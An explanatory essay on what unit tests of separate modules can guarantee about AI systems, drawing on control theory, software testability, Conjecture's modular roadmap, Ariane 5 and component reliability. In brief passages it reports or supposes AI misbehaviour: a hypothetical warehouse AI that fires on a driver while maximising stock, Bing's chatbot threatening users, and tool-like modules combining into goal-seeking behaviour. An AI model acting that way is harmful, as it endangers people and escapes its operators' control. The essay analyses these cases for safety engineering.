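# Unit tests of separate modules in AI systems: what they can and cannot guarantee

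## What unit tests, observability and controllability mean

Unit testing means checking a program one module at a time. A module is a part of a system that has a defined interface and can run without the rest, such as the function that calculates sales tax in a web shop. The composed system is all the modules connected and running together in their real surroundings, and it is what customers or passengers deal with. Engineers who build AI systems have adopted unit testing from ordinary software, along with the expectation that if every module is small enough to test and read, people will be able to observe what happens inside the whole system and control it.

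That expectation depends on a handful of technical words, and one of them, "controllability", has two meanings that are easy to swap without noticing.

### A six-line program and its tests

Suppose a shop gives refunds for 30 days after delivery and passes any claim above $100 to an employee. Its refund module could look like this:

```
def decide(order, amount):
    days = orders.age_in_days(order)
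    if days > 30:
        return "refuse"
    if amount > 100:
        return "escalate"
    return "pay"
```

The module takes an order number and an amount and returns one of three words. It gets the order's age by calling another module, the order database. A unit test runs one module alone on chosen inputs and compares its output with what the test's author expects, so the author replaces the database with a test double (also called a "mock"), a stand-in that here always returns 10. The test then calls `decide` with a $40 claim and checks that it returns "pay".

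The test needs what testers call an oracle to decide that "pay" is the right answer. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, define the oracle as the person or machine that judges, for each test, whether the program did what it should. Here the oracle is a comparison with a word that the test's author typed after reading the refund policy. This works for a one-word output but much less well for a page of prose. Bertolino and Strigini add that once the tests run into the thousands, an automated oracle can usually check only some conditions that every correct output meets. Such an oracle also passes wrong outputs that meet those conditions.

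Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that its tests execute. The single test executes four of the six lines, so line coverage is 67 percent. Branch coverage is 50 percent because each `if` has gone only one way. Two more tests, one with an order 45 days old and one with a $250 claim, bring both figures to 100 percent.

Tests with full coverage still miss some mistakes. To estimate how many, an engineer can plant small faults one at a time and rerun the tests after each. The share they detect is the mutation score. For example, the engineer could plant four faults: delete the age check, swap "pay" for "refuse", change `> 30` to `>= 30`, and change `> 100` to `>= 100`. The three tests catch the deletion and the swap but miss both boundary changes, because no test uses an order exactly 30 days old or a claim of exactly $100. The mutation score is therefore 50 percent, even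 though coverage is 100 percent.

In a code review, someone other than the author reads the source before the team accepts it. A reviewer might notice that a claim of minus $50 comes back as "pay". It is harder to notice if the real database function counts days from purchase while the policy counts them from delivery. The reviewer will see this mismatch only by also opening the database module. No unit test of `decide` can reveal it, because the double returns whatever number the test's author gave it. An integration test, which runs two or more real modules together, could expose it.

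### From control theory to circuit boards

Observability and controllability come from the mathematics of steering machines. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman, in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968), dated the first deliberate attempt to formalise them to his own work of 1959. The simplest case is a linear system

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Fx + Gu, \qquad y = Hx$$

where $u$ is what an operator puts in, $y$ is what instruments read, and $x$ is the state, roughly the least one must know about the past to predict the future. A state is controllable if some choice of inputs brings it to zero in finite time. It is unobservable if it leaves no trace in the outputs from then on. With $n$ state variables, the whole system is completely controllable exactly when the matrix $[G, FG, \dots, F^{n-1}G]$ has rank $n$, and a matching condition on $F$ and $H$ covers observability.

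*Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) describes a circuit with a coil and a capacitor, sized so that they balance. The applied voltage drives the magnetic flux in the coil and the charge on the capacitor in exactly the same way, so it can change their sum but not their difference. The current at the terminals depends only on the voltage and the difference. The sum is therefore controllable but unobservable, and the difference is observable but uncontrollable. If the circuit starts at rest, the difference stays at zero, and the circuit looks like a plain resistor from outside even as the flux and charge rise and fall together inside. Kalman's main theorem generalises this result by showing that measurements of inputs and outputs identify the completely controllable and completely observable part of a linear system, "and this part alone". Gilbert (1963) states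 the practical consequence, which is that a system can have modes of behaviour that nobody can ascertain from its available outputs.

Chip designers adopted observability and controllability in the 1970s. *Testability Measures*, a UMBC lecture, traces this to work by Rutman in 1972 and Goldstein in 1979. The designers needed to test for faults deep inside a circuit. *State-of-the-Art Assessment of Testing and Testability of Custom LSI/VLSI Circuits* (Breuer and Carlan, 1982) gives two conditions for testing for such a fault. The tester must be able to set the signal at the fault's location to a value that provokes the fault, and the resulting error must travel to an output line where the tester can read it. Where either is hard, the designer can add an extra input line, called a control point, or an extra output line, called a test point.

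Adding control points can greatly reduce the time needed to test a circuit. A 32-bit counter needs about 4.29 billion pulses to pass through all its states. Splitting it into four 8-bit stages, each with a control point, cuts the longest count to 256. The extra lines need connection pins, which are scarce, so Goldstein's program SCOAP scored every point in a circuit by how hard it was to set or read, and designers added lines where the scores were worst.

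Controllability had become a matter of degree. Chip testers could also add new inputs, whereas Kalman had asked what an operator could do through the inputs a machine already has.

### Freedman's definitions for software

Roy Freedman, then at Polytechnic University in Brooklyn, applied observability and controllability to programs in *Testability of Software Components* (1991). He calls a function observable if different outputs can come only from different inputs. His standard example of a function that is not observable returns X times a global variable, a number stored outside the function that other code can change. While the global variable is 0, F(3) gives 0. After other code sets it to 2, F(3) gives 6. A tester who recorded "F(3) = 0" therefore recorded a result that holds only while the global variable is 0. The remedy is to make the global variable a second input, so that F(3, 0)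 is always 0 and F(3, 2) is always 6.

Freedman's observability is a weaker property than the name suggests. His informal wording, that "distinct outputs are generated from distinct inputs", sounds as if no two inputs could share an output, but his formal condition requires only that the same input always give the same output. By that condition X mod 3, the remainder after dividing X by 3, is observable, although 3 and 6 both give 0 and nobody could tell from the 0 which number went in. On this point his usage comes close to reversing Kalman's. The balanced circuit, started from rest, gives the same current for the same voltage every time because its hidden state never reaches the output. It would therefore count as observable for Freedman, for the same reason that it is unobservable in Kalman's sense.

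Freedman defines a function as controllable if its inputs can produce every value that its declared output type allows. For example, a function that computes X mod 3 is not controllable if its declared output type is any non-negative integer, because it only returns 0, 1 or 2. Narrowing the declared type to the range 0 to 2 makes the function controllable without changing the computation. Freedman calls a function domain testable if it is both observable and controllable.

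The original refund module is not observable, because the database and the calendar are hidden inputs, so `decide` returns "pay" for order A17 this week and "refuse" in two months. It is also not controllable if its declared output is "any text", because it can return almost none of the texts that type allows. A version that takes the number of days directly and returns one of three words is domain testable.

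Each hidden input that a tester makes explicit multiplies the number of test cases. In Freedman's example, the effect of a procedure that prints one character depends on the current column, line, page and file. With the ranges he assumes (30, 66, 10 and 2), an exhaustive test needs 39,600 combinations for every character. He also tried to measure the benefit of a domain-testable specification. Eight students each translated an old text-formatting program and then redesigned it, four of them from such a specification. Relative to their own translation times, those four spent 27 percent less time on the redesign than the other four. The evidence is thin, because the advantage shrinks to about 15 percent without one student in the comparison group, whose redesign took 40 percent longer than the translation.

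Freedman warns that when engineers modify a program to expose hidden state, "the tested component may be different from the actual deployed component." The shop tested `decide(days, amount)`, but its production system also has to get the number of days from somewhere, and the test doesn't cover that step.

Later textbooks used both terms more loosely. TU Delft's course page *Controllability and Observability* follows the software engineer Robert Binder in describing them in terms of the amount of work involved. In this sense, controllability is how easily a tester can put a module into a chosen state or make it produce a chosen output, and observability is how well the module's outputs show the effect of its inputs and internal state.

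### A language-model call as a module

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoder picks one, usually using a pseudo-random number. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy customer-support example in which the text so far is "refund order please" and the next token is one of four actions. Looking up the order has probability 0.637, escalating the case 0.202, asking for clarification 0.142 and denying the request 0.019. Under the paper's sampling rule, the same text leads to the lookup if the random draw is 0.50, the escalation if it is 0.70 and the denial if it is 0.99.

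This is Freedman's global variable again, and part of the remedy is the same. Make the seed, the number that starts the pseudo-random sequence, an explicit input. The seed is only one hidden input among several, though, and Hydari and Iqbal list ways to hold the others still:

| Hidden input | How it changes the output | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling seed | A different draw picks a different token | Fix the seed and the decoding settings |
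| Context | Instructions, history, memory and retrieved documents surround the user's words | Save the full assembled text and replay it |
| Model version | New weights give new probabilities | Pin the version, where the provider allows it |
| Serving conditions | Other requests and other hardware alter the rounding | Control them on one's own machines; usually impossible on a rented service |
| Tool and environment state | A database, web page or clock returns something else | Use snapshots, mocks or recorded tool outputs |

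With all of these fixed, they write, the output is a deterministic function of its inputs. So a language-model call can satisfy Freedman's condition, and the mathematics of such models is not inherently random.

Serving conditions are hard to control. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) disputes many engineers' assumption that results are reproducible with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero, a setting that makes the decoder always take the likeliest token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes commercial model services whose outputs still vary at temperature zero, mainly because of other customers' requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a server processes several requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, which changes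 how the results are rounded. A tiny difference can change the choice of one early token, and every later token then follows from a different text.

The lab measured the effect in 2025 by running one prompt 1,000 times. Standard serving software produced 80 different completions, but every run gave the same completion once the engineers had rewritten the arithmetic so that batch size did not affect the results, according to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The change slowed one job from 26 seconds to 42. Providers also offer partial remedies. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI lets customers set a seed and returns a "system fingerprint" to help them track changes on its side. In chip designers' terms, the seed is a control point and the fingerprint is a test point. The fingerprint lets a customer see that the configuration has changed, but the customer cannot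 change it back.

Controllability, Freedman's other property, is harder to establish here. If the declared output is any text at all, nobody can check that every text can be produced. A tester can look for an input that produces each output if the declared outputs are limited to the four support actions. The denial has only about a one-in-fifty chance of appearing, so producing it will take many runs or a chosen random draw.

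His warning fully applies here. A model with a frozen context, recorded tool outputs and arithmetic that batching doesn't affect is easy to test, but it differs in each of those respects from a deployed model that uses live tools to serve unknown users.

### From tested modules to a system people can steer

The reasoning behind the expectation, set out in full, goes like this:

1. Divide the system into small modules with narrow interfaces.
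2. Test each module alone and have somebody other than its author read it. Small size makes both feasible.
3. People understand a module that has passed its tests and its review.
4. If people understand every module, they understand the composed system.
5. If they understand the composed system, they can see what it is doing and can correct or stop it.

Aalborg University's *Test of Object-oriented Programs* lists two conditions for testability besides observability and controllability: the program must be divisible into parts that engineers can test individually, and there must be a specification of correct behaviour. Refund rules easily meet the second condition, but an instruction like "Be a helpful assistant" does not, so a test oracle has little to compare the output with.

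A single pass shows only that one version of one module, given one input, particular doubles and a particular hidden state, produced an output that the oracle accepted. Concluding that the module is understood takes more care. If the module is observable in Freedman's sense, every later run on that input will produce the same output, but otherwise the run is only a sample. A test that expects the toy support agent to look up the order will pass three times in a row about a quarter of the time, even though the agent does something else in more than a third of its runs.

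Getting from one input to all inputs requires either exhaustive testing or an inference. For the rewritten refund module exhaustive testing is realistic: a year of days and whole-dollar claims up to $1,000 make 366,366 cases, which a laptop can run in seconds. Most modules are far too big for that, and Bertolino and Strigini state the familiar limit that no testing short of exhaustive can prove a program free of faults. What a run of passes can do is shift the odds. Let $p$ be the probability, before testing, that the program has no faults, and let $\theta$ be the chance that a faulty version fails on any one run. After $T$ passes with a perfect oracle, the chance that the next run fails is

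$$\frac{(1-p)(1-\theta)^T\,\theta}{p + (1-p)(1-\theta)^T}$$

Bertolino and Strigini define testability, informally, as the probability that a program will fail under test if it contains a fault. They show that raising it can leave a program less trustworthy even after it passes its tests. Suppose a complex program has a 1 percent chance of being fault-free before testing, and then passes ten tests. If its faults show up in 1 run out of 100, the next run has about a 1 percent chance of failing. If they show up in 1 run out of 10, the chance is nearly 10 percent, because ten passes are too few to rule out faults and any that remain cause failures more often. With many more tests, or a simpler program, higher testability makes a program that passes more trustworthy. The calculation also assumes that test inputs arrive in the same mix as real ones, which is almost never true of hand-picked unit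 tests.

Understanding each module may not be enough to understand the whole system. One reason is that modules that are observable on their own can stop being observable when they run together.

The last step of the argument uses "controllability" in a different sense. For testers, it means how easily they can drive a module into a chosen state or output before release, with test doubles replacing the neighbouring modules and the hidden inputs exposed. The conclusion is about operator control, which is people's ability to see what a running system does and to correct or stop it. The running system has no test doubles, and the database, the customers and the clock supply the inputs that the tester used to choose.

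The slip is partly understandable, because in Kalman's theory "controllability" did refer to steering a system. His 1968 lectures include a theorem that an operator can give a constant linear system any desired dynamics by feeding its state back into its inputs if and only if the system is completely controllable. Every completely controllable system of this kind can therefore be made stable. The theorem does derive operator control from controllability, but it requires linearity, the equations of the entire running system and the inputs an operator really has, and unit-test results provide none of these.

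`decide` is highly controllable in the tester's sense, because a tester can make it return any of its three words by choosing the days and the amount. But suppose it is connected to a payment service that handles 2,000 claims an hour, and a database fault reports every order as delivered today. It will then approve every claim up to $100 until someone with the authority to intervene notices and finds a way to stop it. The unit tests don't provide an alarm for the fault or a way to shut the system off. An old furnace controller can have the opposite problem, with tangled code that nobody has managed to test but a button on the wall that cuts the gas.

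## Proposals to build AI from small, tested modules

The idea of making AI safe by testing it in pieces predates today's language models. In 2012, people worried about advanced AI debated whether it would be safer as a tool that only gives advice, like a route planner, than as a program that acts by itself. In the online discussion that followed, one participant suggested dividing an AI into very small modules and testing each one separately. Each module would have a contract, the software engineering term for a statement of what a module assumes about its inputs and what it then guarantees about its outputs. Testers would look for valid inputs that produced an invalid output. Whenever they found one, the designers would either repair the module and restart its tests or narrow the range of inputs that counted as valid. If they narrowed the range, a neighbouring module would have to never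 send the excluded inputs, and might need a redesign. Other people would work purely on paper, looking for sequences of valid messages that could end badly. After years of this, the designers would have a tightly specified AI that nobody had yet run as a whole.

A second participant replied that the tricky part is getting from certified pieces to a certified system. The first agreed and added an intermediate stage in which testers join two modules that have each passed, test the pair as one module, and repeat the process with larger combinations. The first then asked whether an AI could show any pathological behaviour that does not already appear, in some detectable but harmless form, in some subset of its modules. This is the most important question for the approach. In a half-joking example, a driver arrives to collect a delivery during a test of a warehouse AI, and a perimeter camera signals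 a gun turret to open fire. The testers suspect that the AI is maximising the stock in the warehouse instead of deliveries, and they learn this before any real driver arrives. The second participant answered that proving an AI safe requires a theory that defines safety precisely in mathematical terms.

If every fault in an AI also appeared in some smaller group of its modules, testing those groups would be enough, but there are many of them. An AI with 30 modules has 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and 27,405 groups of four, and none of those tests would detect a fault that takes five modules to produce. Adding the modules one at a time and testing after each addition takes only 29 tests, but the last is a test of the entire AI. Researchers have also proved that modules that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination, so anyone who wants to rely on testing smaller groups has to show that it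 is enough for a particular design.

### Conjecture's plan to fence in the opaque parts

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the London AI company Conjecture, proposes building AI from small, tested modules. The company's goal was an AI whose abilities engineers could predict and hold at roughly the human level, but it did not promise that the AI would have good values. It called computation that works without anyone knowing how "Magic", a category that includes most of modern machine learning and much of human intuition. Engineers would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where and why they used it.

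This record-keeping is modeled on the programming language Rust. Rust normally rules out unsafe memory accesses, and a programmer who needs one has to put it in a block marked `unsafe`, so a reviewer hunting for a memory error knows where to look first. Conjecture wanted the same for opaque computation, which a system could contain only in marked places. The analogy makes the plan look slightly stronger than it is, because Rust's compiler checks the code outside the marked blocks, whereas a language model's wrong answer is ordinary text and can pass out of its block into code that treats it like any other text.

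The AI is limited to human-level ability because people have long experience with what humans can do and how they fail, and laws and institutions assume those limits. The company wanted an AI that plays chess well for the same reasons that a strong human player does. It proposed testing a builder's success by replacing the people in any organisation with the emulations and checking whether the organisation's behaviour changes drastically. The system would emulate reasoning rather than brain cells, so a step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, provided it had no unexplained side effects.

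In the same document, Conjecture concedes that composing simpler systems is a slower path to general AI. It compares the chess program Deep Blue, which needed a lot of custom human work, with AlphaZero, which was far stronger and is in some sense simpler. Conjecture also accepts that a malicious or negligent user could still do great harm, and it withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build more powerful systems.

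### The five phases of the roadmap

Leahy and Alfour (2024) published more of the engineering in December 2024, in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. By their definition, people want AI to carry out any instructions you could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern, but could not yet express in ordinary code. They want to treat such instructions as software that somebody designs, tests and maintains.

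Leahy and Alfour cite a former employee's online description of Oracle's database as a warning. The program has millions of lines of code and thousands of interacting settings, and nobody understands all of it. Changing one line means running millions of tests for days, after which thousands fail and the programmer adjusts settings until they pass. Leahy and Alfour think AI development is worse, because Oracle's engineers can at least test each part in isolation. Nobody knows how to test the inside of a neural network that way, and improving its score on one evaluation often lowers its score on another. But the Oracle example also shows that tests don't produce understanding, since on this account nobody knows how the program works despite its millions of tests. The roadmap therefore depends at least as much on keeping programs simple as on testing them.

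**Phase 1** is infrastructure. The company's platform, Tactics, lets a programmer write a small program called a tactic and gives it a web interface through which other programs can call it. A tactic can be as short as this:

```
selected_animal = $do("give me a random fluffy mammal")
```

This is a full module because it has an interface and runs without the rest of the system. It is awkward to test, though, because its answer varies from run to run and can't be compared with one expected word. An automated test could check the answer against a list of mammals, but someone would still have to decide which mammals count as fluffy.

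**Phase 2** is a programming language, CTAC, in which calls to a language model are a built-in operation. Leahy and Alfour hoped it would let programmers set exactly what context each call receives and track uncertainty as a program runs. They also wanted commands that examine a program's recent steps and, if something looks wrong, halt the program until a person has checked it. Their inspiration was Ltac, a language for directing the proof assistant Coq. In Ltac, a programmer can `try` a step, and if the step fails, the proof returns to its previous state. This is an attractive way to confine an unreliable module whose effects stay inside the program, but it cannot recover money that a refund program has already paid out.

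**Phase 3** covers how to add more tasks without losing track of them. The example is Voyager, an agent (a language model that acts in steps through software tools) that uses GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 writes short JavaScript programs, called skills, that control the game, and later skills can call earlier ones. People can therefore read what the system has learned as ordinary code. Leahy and Alfour propose letting people review a skill before it runs, watch and pause it while it runs, and afterwards read the trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations.

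Voyager also shows a problem with this plan. Its early skills had clear names such as `craftChest.js`, but later ones included `catchFiveFishSafely.js` and `mineFiveCoalOresV2.js`, which suggests that the library was filling up with near-duplicates that would be tedious to maintain. The proposed remedies are better type systems, better debuggers, eventually AI-run reviews and tests, and a revival of complexity measures such as cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. The refund module `decide`, with its two `if` statements, scores 3. The fluffy-mammal tactic scores only 1, because the count excludes the enormous network that the tactic calls. The roadmap proposes improved versions of these measures, which would first have to account for the complexity of such networks.

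**Phase 4** is the first phase to work inside the network. It covers abilities that are hard to write as code, such as a writing style or a quick reaction that should not have to pass through a long chain of written steps. For these, Leahy and Alfour want "deliberate teaching": add one piece of knowledge to a model, check whether and how the model absorbed it, see what else changed, and undo the addition if something unintended happened. The end point would be an "empty" language model that has learned patterns but no facts, to which engineers would add facts one by one. Leahy and Alfour expect this kind of control to make "cognitive unit tests" possible, but they call the research it depends on highly speculative. Building an empty model was too expensive for their company, so it worked on fine-tuning existing models instead.

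**Phase 5** is Cognitive Emulation, in which programs written in this way reproduce human methods of thinking. One milestone would be to turn the tricks that mathematicians pass on by word of mouth into reusable software. The authors deferred the question of how to describe human cognition well enough to do this. In December 2024, Tactics was open to outside users, CTAC was an early proof of concept, and the tools for looking inside networks were still in-house.

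### Perrow's accidents and the case for loose coupling

Another argument for modules is simpler and has little to do with emulating people. *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs* points out that nearly all large programs, including existing AI systems, already consist of separate routines that pass each other selected inputs and outputs. Programmers write small routines because they are easier to read, reuse, divide among a team and test. The post predicts that modular AI will be superior in the near term for similar reasons.

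Others draw on the study of industrial accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. He sorted systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In a pipeline, the parts work in sequence, and an operator can see where a fault is. In a nuclear plant, the parts affect each other in ways that operators can't easily follow. The parts are also tightly coupled, meaning that a disturbance in one reaches the next before anyone has time to think.

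Applied to AI, the argument supports using many small specialised modules instead of one general model. Engineers would start from a base model with limited abilities, attach a specialist module when a task needs it, and remove or reset the module afterwards. They could put delays and checks between modules, and test the most safety-critical ones most thoroughly. Microsoft tried a crude version of the reset when its Bing chatbot began threatening users, apparently because of long conversations. The company limited each session to five turns, which did not require a better understanding of the model.

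The refund system shows why looser coupling can matter more than better tests. While the faulty database makes every order look new, the shop can lose up to $200,000 an hour. If the system holds every payment for a day and sends an alert when the total jumps, an employee can cancel the payments before they go out, without any change to the module's tests.

It is less clear that a trained network can be divided cleanly into separate modules. A method called Model Disassembling and Assembling cuts an image classifier into pieces that each recognise a single category of object. Single pieces typically matched or beat the original network on their own category, but combining many of them sometimes reduced performance.

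Perrow's argument only partly supports certifying modules separately. The accidents he studied come from several small failures that interact in a way nobody foresaw, and each failure may look trivial alone. Dividing one model into thirty creates new places for that to happen. His argument is a reason to leave slack between the modules and, where possible, to make them independent. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, also relies on independence when it validates two perception systems separately.

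### Can it compete, and where does the thinking happen?

Critics of Conjecture's plan mostly doubted that it could keep up with end-to-end training, in which one large network learns the whole task from data. Before deep learning, researchers had spent decades trying to assemble intelligence from parts they understood, and end-to-end training then did far better. In their view, a team that insists on understandable parts is working on a harder problem and started late. One critic added that the gap between an AI capable enough to help with safety research and a dangerous one is probably small, so someone else's end-to-end system would likely become dangerous first.

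Connor Leahy replied that no technical safety work matters unless something stops reckless developers, so the plan requires government limits on superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour also write that their roadmap assumes the world does not go straight for superintelligence. A critic objected that such limits would have to separate systems people can understand from systems they can't, a blurry line that developers have strong reasons to cross. Leahy's position is coherent, but it means good engineering alone cannot make the plan succeed. The leading developers have kept training ever more capable end-to-end models.

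The other large doubt is whether the difficult thinking will happen in code that people can inspect. Suppose the shop replaces the rules in `decide` with a single call that asks a language model whether a claim looks fraudulent. The surrounding code is still short and readable, but all of the judgment now happens inside the model, where nobody can follow it. Leahy's answer to this kind of worry is to use as much code as possible and keep the neural part as small as possible, but he also says that there is no theory for predicting which tasks code can handle. Ordinary code is very bad at recognising dogs, for example, which neural networks do easily. Without such a theory, nobody knows how small the opaque part can get, and it may stay large for the tasks that people would pay most for.

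*Intelligence modules* suggests some checks for hidden abilities. The module's behaviour should be only about as complex as its task. It should keep working when testers add noise or slightly alter the modules around it. Its program should also be "distant" from having other capabilities, meaning that it would take large changes to turn it into something else. A general intelligence whose goal happens to be understanding language would fail, because it would be easy to turn into a module with a different purpose.

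A call to a general-purpose language model fails that last standard, because the model that names a fluffy mammal can also write software or draft a threatening letter, depending on the prompt. Thirty tactics that call the same model are also less separate than they look on a diagram. If the model has a blind spot, all thirty may have it, and a tactic that checks another's work may miss an error for the same reason the other made it.

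Limiting each module to human-level ability does not limit the whole system to that level. Software can run much faster than people and in many copies, and existing institutions have never had to supervise a large group of human-level workers thinking at high speed. Combining tools that have no goals of their own can also produce a system that acts as if it had one. Well-intentioned modules could notice where their joint work was heading and adjust, but only if each was capable enough to understand the whole system. The modules are made small to keep them from being that capable.

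### What would have to be true

For this approach to give people an AI that they can see into and steer, the world has to cooperate in several ways:

1. Most of the work that people want from AI breaks down into steps simple enough to test, with only minor judgments left to opaque calls.
2. For each step, somebody can say what a correct output is and can afford to check it.
3. The inputs that reach a module in real use resemble the ones in its tests, including those that come from other modules and from people trying to cause trouble.
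4. Dangerous behaviour appears first in groups of modules small enough to test, or else follows from a theory that engineers know how to apply.
5. Reviewers keep up with the library of modules, even when the AI is writing most of the new ones.
6. Many human-level modules running together at machine speed stay within limits that human institutions can handle.
7. Developers who work this way have enough time to finish before somebody else builds a dangerous system by a faster route.

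## Calculating a system's behaviour from tests of its modules

Testers need a rule for when to stop, such as "run every line at least once". Software engineers call such a rule an adequacy criterion, because it defines when a set of tests is adequate for a program. In 1986 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker published ten axioms for judging these criteria. Eight apply to all software, and the other two are about programs that contain other programs or run after them. Rosenblum's *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software* (1997) quotes both and then tries to build something more usable.

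### Weyuker's two axioms

The axiom of anticomposition is about a program P that passes its results to a program Q. A set of tests can be adequate for P, and the values that P passes on can be adequate tests for Q, while the same set is inadequate for the pair. Suppose the shop's refund program first works out what the customer paid and then what share of it to give back:

```
# P
if is_gift:
    paid = 0

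# Q
if partly_returned:
    share = value_returned / paid
```

One test uses a gift that the recipient returns in full, and another uses an ordinary order of which the customer returns half. Together the tests take both routes through P and both routes through Q. But P and Q combined have four routes, and the program divides by zero on one of the two untested routes, where a gift's recipient returns half of it. Two tests can take every branch of ten such `if` statements in a row and still leave 1,022 of the 1,024 routes untested.

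Line coverage and branch coverage can't detect this gap. Every line of the joined program belongs to either P or Q, so once every line of each has run, coverage of the pair is 100 percent. Memon explains in *Properties of Criteria* that the axiom rules out any criterion with no provision for testing how pieces of a program interact. Neither line coverage nor branch coverage has such a provision, so the axiom excludes both.

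In the reverse case, called antidecomposition, tests that are adequate for a whole program can be inadequate for a part of it. Memon gives the example of a program that reads two numbers, sorts them with a general sorting routine and prints them. Testing this program, however thoroughly, only runs the routine on lists of two numbers. If an engineer copies the routine into another program, its years of working correctly in the first are almost no evidence of how it will handle a list of a thousand.

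### Counting only the inputs that arrive

Rosenblum calls the axioms "undeniably true" but of limited use. They treat a program as a sequence of statements, which is a poor description of modules that call each other. They also assume that testers satisfy a criterion completely, which testers rarely do. Finally, they show only that bad cases exist, so a tester can't use them to tell whether a particular program is one.

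Rosenblum's repair considers only the inputs that the larger program sends to a module, which are part of the range the module accepts. He calls these inputs relevant. A criterion such as line coverage sorts a module's inputs into overlapping groups, one for the inputs that run each line, and ordinarily requires a test from every group. Rosenblum requires a *relevant* test from every group that contains a relevant input. He also allows percentages, so a test set can be, for example, 80 percent adequate for a given program.

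The three tests of the refund module `decide` all used positive amounts and reached 100 percent line coverage, which makes them 100 percent adequate in the ordinary sense. Suppose an accounting program uses the module only to check corrections to earlier refunds, and enters each correction as a negative amount. The tests are 0 percent adequate for this program, because it will never send any of the three tested inputs, or anything much like them. A test set can also be adequate for a particular user without covering the whole module. A shop that sells nothing above $80 never reaches the "escalate" line, so two tests are enough for that shop, although they leave that line untested.

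Rosenblum applies the same idea to integration tests. A set of tests for the larger program is adequate for the module if together they make the program send the module a relevant input from every group. A test that never reaches the module doesn't count towards this, even if it raises the program's coverage.

In practice, the developer of a module often doesn't know who will use it, and would have to run more tests for every new customer. This problem affects the tactics on Conjecture's platform, which other programs can call over the web. Rosenblum also points out that another developer can replace a neighbouring module while the system is running. Tests that were adequate may then become inadequate without the tester knowing. Anyone who builds on a rented language model has this problem.

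He also concedes that ordinary coverage may find many faults whatever the larger program does, and that the question needed more experiments. That seems right, since a test on an irrelevant input can still reveal a fault that matters. But it is a mistake to count that test as evidence about inputs unlike the one tested.

### Ariane 5

The European launcher Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The trade journalist Furniss reports that it was carrying four science satellites worth more than $500 million.

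The fault was in the inertial reference system, which measures how a rocket is moving and which way it is pointing. The same type of system had worked on Ariane 5's predecessor, Ariane 4. Part of its software aligned the instruments before launch and kept running for a while after lift-off. This part had to fit a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767. The designers had protected several other variables against excessive values, but not this one. The Board found that nobody had fully analysed what values it might take after lift-off. On Ariane 4 this did no harm, because the trajectory in the first 40 seconds kept the number small. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory and picked up horizontal speed much faster.

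The rocket had two inertial systems in case one broke. Both ran the same software and processed the same motion data, and they failed 72 milliseconds apart. According to BTW Media's account of the inquiry, the active system then sent out a diagnostic bit pattern, which the onboard computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. When the rocket was at an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow, the boosters tore away from the main stage, and the rocket destroyed itself, as it was designed to do in such a case.

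In Rosenblum's terms, Ariane 4's flights had tested the module on the inputs relevant to Ariane 4. ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) attributes the failure to "specification and design errors" in the inertial software, and the Board concluded that Ariane 5's extensive reviews and tests had not included adequate analysis and testing of that system. The Cluster satellites' project manager, John Creland, told Furniss that management had refused to approve a system test when it decided to reuse the Ariane 4 equipment. Such a test could well have revealed the problem, since simulations after the accident reproduced the failure when investigators used the real trajectory.

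Relevance alone would not have been enough to find the fault, because the line of code that overflowed runs on every input, including the small velocities of the first few seconds of an Ariane 5 flight. One test from the fifth second would be relevant and would execute the line, which is all that Rosenblum's definition requires when the criterion is line coverage, but it would not cause the overflow. To find the fault, a tester needed either the whole trajectory or a group of inputs labelled "high horizontal velocity". The Board's remedy was closer to the whole trajectory. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists closed-loop tests of the complete system, in which the simulated rocket responds to the computer's commands and its new motion becomes the next input. These tests would use realistic input data and as much real equipment as possible. The Board also wanted the alignment function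 switched off immediately after lift-off and every sensor to keep sending its best available data.

### Failure rates for each kind of input

Rosenblum's definition gives the same weight to a kind of input that arrives once a year as to one that arrives every second. Hamlet, Mason and Woit, in *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, add frequencies and aim to calculate a system's reliability before anyone builds it. They base their approach on the data sheets for mechanical parts, where a designer can look up, for example, how long a bearing will last if the machine stays within stated limits. Software has no such single figure, because its reliability depends on its operational profile, which is how often each kind of input reaches it in real use. The developer who tests a module doesn't know that profile.

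They therefore leave the profile blank. The developer divides the module's possible inputs into groups that don't overlap, runs random tests within each group, and publishes a failure rate $f_i$ for each. The system designer fills in the share $h_i$ of inputs that will come from each group. The module's reliability, the probability that it handles the next input correctly, is then

$$R = \sum_i h_i\,(1 - f_i)$$

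Suppose a module reads the price from a photograph of a receipt. It fails on 0.1 percent of printed receipts (type A) and 20 percent of handwritten ones (type B). If 99 receipts in 100 are printed, it fails on

$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.20 = 0.00299$$

or about 0.3 percent of receipts. At a 50/50 mix the figure is 0.1005, about 10 percent. Nothing about the module has changed, and its data sheet is the same in both cases.

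Ordinary testing can easily miss this. A developer who tests 100 random receipts from the 99/1 mix has a 74 percent chance of seeing no failures. With the 50/50 mix, all 100 would pass only about once in 40,000 attempts. Handwritten receipts make up 1 percent of the 99/1 mix but account for two thirds of its failures, so a small error in estimating their share substantially changes the calculated failure rate.

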